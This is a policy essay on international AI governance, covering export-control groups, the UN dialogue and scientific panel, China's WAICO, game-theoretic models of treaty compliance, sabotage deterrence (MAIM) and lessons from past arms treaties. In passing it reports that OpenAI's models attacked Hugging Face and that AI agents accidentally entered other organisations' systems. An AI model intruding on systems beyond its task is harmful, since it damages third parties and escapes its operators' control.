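The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that a firmer arrangement can lead governments to adopt common export controls. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India's nuclear test, and published shared guidelines in 1978. France abandoned the sale of a plutonium reprocessing plant to Pakistan that year, though American pressure probably mattered more than the guidelines. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the suppliers agreed in 1992 to also control equipment with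 both civil and nuclear uses. The group now has 48 members, including China.

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 with the G7 countries. Members agreed on a strong presumption against exporting missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which is roughly what it takes to deliver a simple nuclear weapon. The controls helped to end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi backing, and Argentina joined the regime in 1993. But North Korea stayed outside and by itself undid much of what the members had achieved, by selling missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria.

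Countries outside the groups objected that the members were deciding for everyone else who could be trusted. Many countries without nuclear weapons thought a private club was rewriting the bargain they had accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's space agency has a more specific grievance, over a deal to buy rocket engines that burn very cold liquid fuel from Russia, along with the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992, and the next year Russia withdrew the technology but still supplied engines. Indian officials argued that such engines take too long to fuel to be much use in a missile. India built its own, flew one successfully in 2014, and joined the missile regime in 2016.

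For AI, the most important difference between the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Pax Silica is that only the nuclear group included the main rival. The Soviet Union belonged from the start, because both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from third countries. Pax Silica leaves out China, and American chip controls are largely aimed at it. A supplier group that excludes a rival can slow it down, but it can't also be where the rivals agree on limits. Exclusion also gives China a reason to build its own supply chain, after which the group would control much less.

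### The UN dialogue

Supporters of a universal forum argue that states bearing the risks of AI should help set the rules, even if they build no AI systems. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call this "legitimacy through inclusion and universality". They concede that the G7 and similar bodies can move faster on technical standards, but say that 118 countries were outside all existing international AI initiatives and that more than 150 have no major computing hub. The figure of 118 comes from a 2024 UN review, so newer organisations have probably reduced it.

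The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 as a place to talk, without the power to negotiate. It meets for two days a year and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij want it to produce a "Roadmap" with six annexes, including one on testing frontier models and another on access to compute. Governments would have to negotiate those annexes, so the Assembly would first have to give the Dialogue or another body a mandate to negotiate.

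At the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to the transcript in the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The EU's delegate asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, while the US delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth. At a private Brookings discussion later that month, some experts saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, but others thought the talks had been too abstract.

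Only governments put capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand. They were not necessarily indifferent to safety. A health ministry with no AI tools may well see going without them as the more immediate danger. But their priority suggests that a universal safety agreement would have to include money or technology, as the ozone agreement did. An agreement on limits alone would be difficult to reach at the UN.

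### The scientific panel and the question of its independence

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members come from all five UN regions. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

According to the United Nations, the panel's first report warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through misuse. It estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also said that governments need evidence to act, but that clear evidence may arrive too late. But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel.

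Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence* in Tech Policy Press on 8 July. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed such a panel. Independence is hard to establish here because governments helped choose the members, and many leading AI researchers have worked for, or taken money from, the companies they would have to assess. The panel's rules allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This spreads influence, but readers still can't tell whether a member's funding affected a finding. Publishing each member's interests and naming who wrote each chapter would help more.

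People also cite the agreement between the panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that experts are converging. Bengio chairs both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He also asked them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with an agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Participants at the summit also asked for shared regional pools of AI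 chips.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account.

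A secretary-general can ask for negotiations, but only governments can open them. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised a session after that. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline. His record on autonomous weapons is discouraging. In 2023 he called for a binding treaty on them by 2026, and in his November speech to the Council he was still asking governments to start negotiating one. A non-binding text on testing and incident reports seems possible within a year, but independent oversight of American and Chinese developers does not.

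### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

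By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It was still preparing for full operation. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications (Magliveras, 2026). The governing council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting. If all 38 countries ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could carry a vote. With only three members, two would make a quorum and could carry a vote. China and one partner could therefore settle the procedures before most of the founders had ratified, though they would have reason not to offend the others.

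WAICO offers its members wider access to AI technology and services, cooperation on safe and ethical AI, and help building their own capacity. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson saying that every country has a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". That promise is attractive to governments that saw Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, but it has little to do with limiting what anyone builds.

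Critics suspect that WAICO is a vehicle for Chinese influence. China proposed it, hosts it and can shape its early rules, and Tanner and colleagues describe it as part of China's ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. However, each member has one vote, and Guterres attended the signing. He later called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, though Xinhua is Chinese state media.

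The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in Beijing in 2016, is a useful comparison for WAICO. American officials had similar suspicions about the bank, but Britain, Germany and France joined. In 2022 the bank suspended its business with Russia, a close partner of China, after the invasion of Ukraine. The next year its Canadian communications chief resigned, saying that Communist Party members dominated the bank, and Canada froze its ties. The bank denied the charge. Western members probably made it harder for China to run the bank as it pleased, and WAICO has no Western members.

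Joining does not have to mean choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

### The American objection to global rules

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules at home as well. "Globalist" fits better with his September speech to the UN General Assembly, in which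 he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

There are serious objections to negotiating AI rules among all UN members. Most members don't build frontier AI, so they would lose little directly if it slowed down. Some would vote for rules mainly to gain access to the technology. Closed states could cheat more easily than democracies with independent courts and a free press, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. And a text may be out of date by the time 193 governments accept it. But the General Assembly can't bind the United States to a treaty without its consent. The more realistic worry is that foreign rules and standards would put pressure on American companies.

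At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called on the United States and China to coordinate against AI's security risks. Dario Amodei had told the Security Council in September that "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify them, and then a global alert system. This order would not require Washington to accept a world regulator at the outset.

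Pakistan's foreign minister shared some of Trump's suspicion of safety rules, but for the opposite reason, warning the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, also thought control by a few companies and countries was the bigger risk. When OpenAI's models attacked his company in the summer, safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model.

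The United States also makes rules for other countries. Its November chip rule singled out five countries, none of which voted on it. Two of them, Brazil and Indonesia, had signed up to WAICO four months earlier. The US government therefore objects more to rules that other governments help write than to international rules in general.

### What middle powers can bargain with

A middle power, in this context, is a country that can't match American or Chinese AI but has something that one of them needs.

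| Asset | Main holders | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan | The machines contain American parts, and China is developing substitutes |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Both rely on the United States for their security |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Canada, Norway | Developers can go elsewhere |
| Large markets | EU, India | Washington can retaliate with tariffs |
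| Data | Countries with large populations or little-digitised languages | A company that has a copy no longer needs the provider |

Chip equipment is the strongest of these assets. When the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, it could not make the restrictions fully effective without Dutch and Japanese help, and it spent months persuading both governments to adopt their own controls. Both could influence the timing and scope of those controls, but neither gained a lasting say in American chip policy. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, they could ask for more, such as a seat in any talks on a chip registry that depended on their factories. Their reliance on American protection makes an open confrontation with the United States unlikely.

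A large market gives a government influence over a company when the company wants the customers more than it dislikes the rules. The EU can require tests from any developer that sells there, but in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months. Energy has helped the Gulf states get chips more than it has given them influence over safety. Data may be the easiest asset to overvalue, because a government can sell it to each developer only once.

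A country can also bargain with its signature when a treaty would fail without it. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not oblige them to negotiate on disarmament. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for changes, and the final text of 1968 included that duty, along with stronger promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers gave way because the treaty would have been pointless without those countries. Today, few middle powers could wreck a US–China limit on frontier training by refusing to sign. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, more of them will be able to, and Washington and Beijing will have more reason to offer them concessions. Middle powers should ask for terms that can be checked, because the disarmament promise of 1968 had no timetable.

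## What keeps governments in an agreement

No court can force a powerful state to pay damages the way a domestic court can force a company. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both governments have accepted its authority, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto attempts to enforce a judgment. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. The largest powers still seem reluctant to accept outside judges. When Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they stressed "the principle of state consent" in a joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), and said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.

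States can enforce an agreement only through what they can do to each other. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party stays in because it would lose more than it would gain by leaving.

### When restraint pays over time

In the one-round race where the loss from a catastrophe is 200, each government gets 46 if both restrain themselves, 60 if it races alone and 10 if both race. A government that faces this choice once will race. Now suppose the two governments face it repeatedly, perhaps with each new generation of models, and one of them cheats. Its rival notices after $k$ rounds, and both race from then on.

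Let $T$ be the payoff from cheating, $R$ from joint restraint and $P$ from a joint race. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. Permanent restraint is worth $R/(1-\delta)$. Cheating brings $T$ for $k$ rounds and $P$ in every later round, which is worth

$$\frac{T(1-\delta^k) + P\,\delta^k}{1-\delta}$$

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when $R \ge T(1-\delta^k) + P\,\delta^k$, or

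$$\delta^k \ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With these payoffs the right side is 14/50, or 0.28.

| Rounds before the rival notices | Lowest $\delta$ at which restraint holds | Rounds of joint racing needed as punishment if $\delta$ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 4 |

In the last column, a violation suspends cooperation for a short time instead of ending it for good. A threat to race forever is hard to believe, because after a violation each government would gain 36 a round by returning to restraint. A short suspension is more believable, and it does less damage if the accusation turns out to be wrong. But it deters cheating only if the rival notices quickly.

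Detection therefore matters as much as the penalty. One way to speed it up is to treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself, an option Baker and colleagues mention. The other party could then respond without first proving what was at the site. Punishment also deters leaders less when they care less about the future, for example because they expect to leave office before anyone notices the cheating.

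### If one round could decide everything

All this assumes that the governments will have to deal with each other again. If cheating produced a decisive lead in AI, the cheater would no longer need its rival's cooperation and might have little to fear from punishment.

The example can be changed to include this possibility. Suppose the rival notices fairly soon, so that $\delta^k$ is 0.9, but by then the cheater has a probability $q$ of having gained a permanent lead worth 100 in every later round. Restraint holds only if

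$$0.1 \times 60 + 0.9\,[100q + 10(1-q)] \le 46$$

which requires $q$ to be below about 38%. Without the possibility of a permanent lead, cheating would have been worth only 15 a round on average, so the prospect of winning outright changes the calculation a great deal.

Aarne and Petrie model a race that happens only once. They set the value of the present balance of power at 1, and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth $W$, an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability $d$, and the first to cheat wins an otherwise safe race with probability $p$, then a government keeps the agreement when

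$$W(1-d)\,p < 1$$

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a cheater needs about a 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. Fast detection should keep the cheater's chance close to 50%, because the other side can start racing almost at once. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than their formula suggests.

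Their model implies that an agreement that is easy to leave may last longer. If chips automatically refused to run forbidden training, a government that secretly learned to break the locks could race while its rival's chips were still locked. If the chips only reported what they were doing, the rival could respond as soon as it saw a violation. But both governments would then have a lot of unrestricted compute, so a collapse of the agreement could lead to a sudden and dangerous race.

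Analysts disagree about whether any lead in AI would be decisive. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains for the first country to reach advanced AI from self-reinforcing advantages. An article in Lawfare argues that military technologies have usually spread quickly and that the US–China competition has no finish line. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of American ones, which supports this view. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

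The argument from repeated play is strongest for promises that no government could win the AI race by breaking, such as a promise to warn a rival about incidents. It also applies to a cap on frontier training, as long as the other side can detect a violation and catch up before the lead becomes permanent. If AI research becomes fully automated, there may be very little time to do so.

### Making violations expensive

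The simplest penalty is reciprocal withdrawal, in which one party stops keeping a promise because the other broke it. It needs nobody else's permission, and it can be partial. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, a senior diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about those forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States withheld information in return, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Two parties to an AI agreement could similarly stop exchanging test results but keep to a training cap. Reciprocal withdrawal also harms the government that uses it. A government that responds to unsafe AI development by racing adds to the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce.

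Trade sanctions let a government respond to a violation without taking up the dangerous activity itself, but their record is mixed. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted about a third of some 200 cases as at least partly successful. Robert Pape had re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. These counts may understate the value of sanctions, because when the threat of sanctions works, they are often never imposed.

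Chip sanctions are a weaker threat against China because the United States can't cut off advanced chips it doesn't supply. It would have to relax its export controls first, and China could still retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

Writing penalties into an agreement avoids a long argument later about whether to impose them. The ozone treaty did this with trade limits. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal went further, with a procedure known as snapback. Any participant could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not use their own vetoes to protect it. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. They were legally restored, but China and Russia refused to recognise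 them, and the procedure had no way to make other governments apply them.

Suspending benefits is often easier than imposing sanctions, because the giver only has to stop delivering. But it can also remove the recipient's reason to stay in the agreement. When the 1994 agreement with North Korea broke down, the United States and its partners stopped delivering the fuel oil it provided for in November 2002. The next month, North Korea expelled inspectors and moved to restart its plutonium reactor. A supplier of chips or model access would do better to cut deliveries in stages, so that the recipient still has something to lose.

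### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that can begin without an agreement. They expect a great power to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its own survival and to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every government knew this, none would try to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

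The threat of sabotage is meant to prevent a bid for dominance, and in particular to keep AI systems from carrying out AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which activities would provoke a response, escalate gradually and develop ways to verify each other's claims. Their strongest point is that governments might resort to sabotage even if no one had proposed it, so a known set of warnings could be safer than a surprise attack.

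Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a government that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend resources on protection. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that no government would attempt such a project.

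Governments may also misjudge what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that they could miss a real advance or attack a rival over normal activity. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, adds that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years, and that poor intelligence about rivals would make any race for superintelligence dangerous. The problem isn't unique to their proposal, but a policy of sabotage gives officials a reason to act on poor intelligence. AI also does a growing share of research at the leading companies already, so there may be no obvious moment when a rival crosses the threshold for sabotage.

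The comparison with nuclear weapons is disputed too. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that sabotage would be less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace to its source. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong standard, because the aim is to stop a project before it succeeds, which doesn't require anyone to know who did it. But a victim that doesn't know who was responsible may blame the wrong country. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents accidentally entered other organisations' systems, make that easier to imagine.

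Protection against sabotage creates a further difficulty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to covert interference, the only threat left would be missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to avoid protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But the same protection helps keep criminals and spies from stealing a model, and most people who worry about AI want projects to be better protected.

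Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but that case is not very reassuring. Israel and the United States damaged the programme when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then restricted inspections, and the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

Other researchers propose ways to make governments less afraid of a rival's lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to cheat out of fear or to attack first. Resilience would help most in an assurance game,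 where each government prefers to cooperate if the others do, but it might be of little use against a decisive lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable version of MAIM would need agreed red lines, transparency and verification. To establish these, the two governments would have to negotiate much of what a treaty requires. Sabotage is therefore better seen as a possible fallback if talks fail than as a way to avoid them.

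### How five agreements ended

North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a government can exploit a notice period. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of notice remained. The other parties never agreed on North Korea's legal status under the treaty, and the Security Council imposed no broad sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI agreement should restart the notice period whenever a government suspends its withdrawal. It should also keep chips supplied under the agreement subject to inspection after the recipient leaves.

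The United States followed the rules when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited missile defences. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 because he wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But the two countries had signed a new treaty on warhead cuts three weeks earlier, so the withdrawal did not end all cooperation.

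Six months' notice was reasonable for missile defence, since the first new American interceptors were not in place until 2004. In AI, Wang estimates that the entire American lead is about six months. A government could spend the notice period gathering chips and preparing a training run, then start it the day the limits ended. An agreement therefore has to specify what a departing government may do during the notice period, and inspections should continue until its last day.

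The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended more slowly. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. After almost five years of argument, the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The treaty had no expiry date, but under its terms inspections had stopped in 2001. China, which was not a party, had meanwhile built many missiles of the banned types, giving American officials another reason to leave. Inspections under an AI agreement should last as long as its limits, and regular reviews should consider whether countries outside it have become important.

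When President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The deal did not require notice of withdrawal. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then exceeded them in steps, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The deal's snapback provision could restore UN sanctions if Iran violated the terms, but the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving. If China accepted inspections in return for American chips, it would have good reason to ask what the United States would lose by stopping the supply.

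New START expired on 5 February 2026 because the United States and Russia had not replaced it. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. In January 2026 Trump told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires," as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). DW (2026) reported that Trump said the treaty was "badly negotiated" and was being "grossly violated", and that he called for a better one.

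American officials wanted a new agreement to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join negotiations then. Gottemoeller (2026), who had led the American negotiating team, still argued for keeping New START's limits for another year in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*. She warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if the United States expanded first. Russia said in February that it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. This arrangement is self-enforcing without a treaty, but with no inspections, neither side can easily check how many warheads the other's missiles carry.

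Replacement talks have made little progress. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In Shenzhen the three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which was a small sign of movement.

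New START could lapse if its parties did nothing. An AI agreement will need frequent reviews because its thresholds go out of date, but a missed review shouldn't end it. The old limits could stay in force until the parties agree on new ones or one of them formally gives notice of withdrawal. This rule would favour whoever benefits from the old limits, so a government might accept it only if the thresholds also tightened automatically.

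A change of government can end even a treaty with broad support. The US Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but later presidents withdrew from both without a Senate vote. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, although the courts have not yet tested whether such a law can bind a president.
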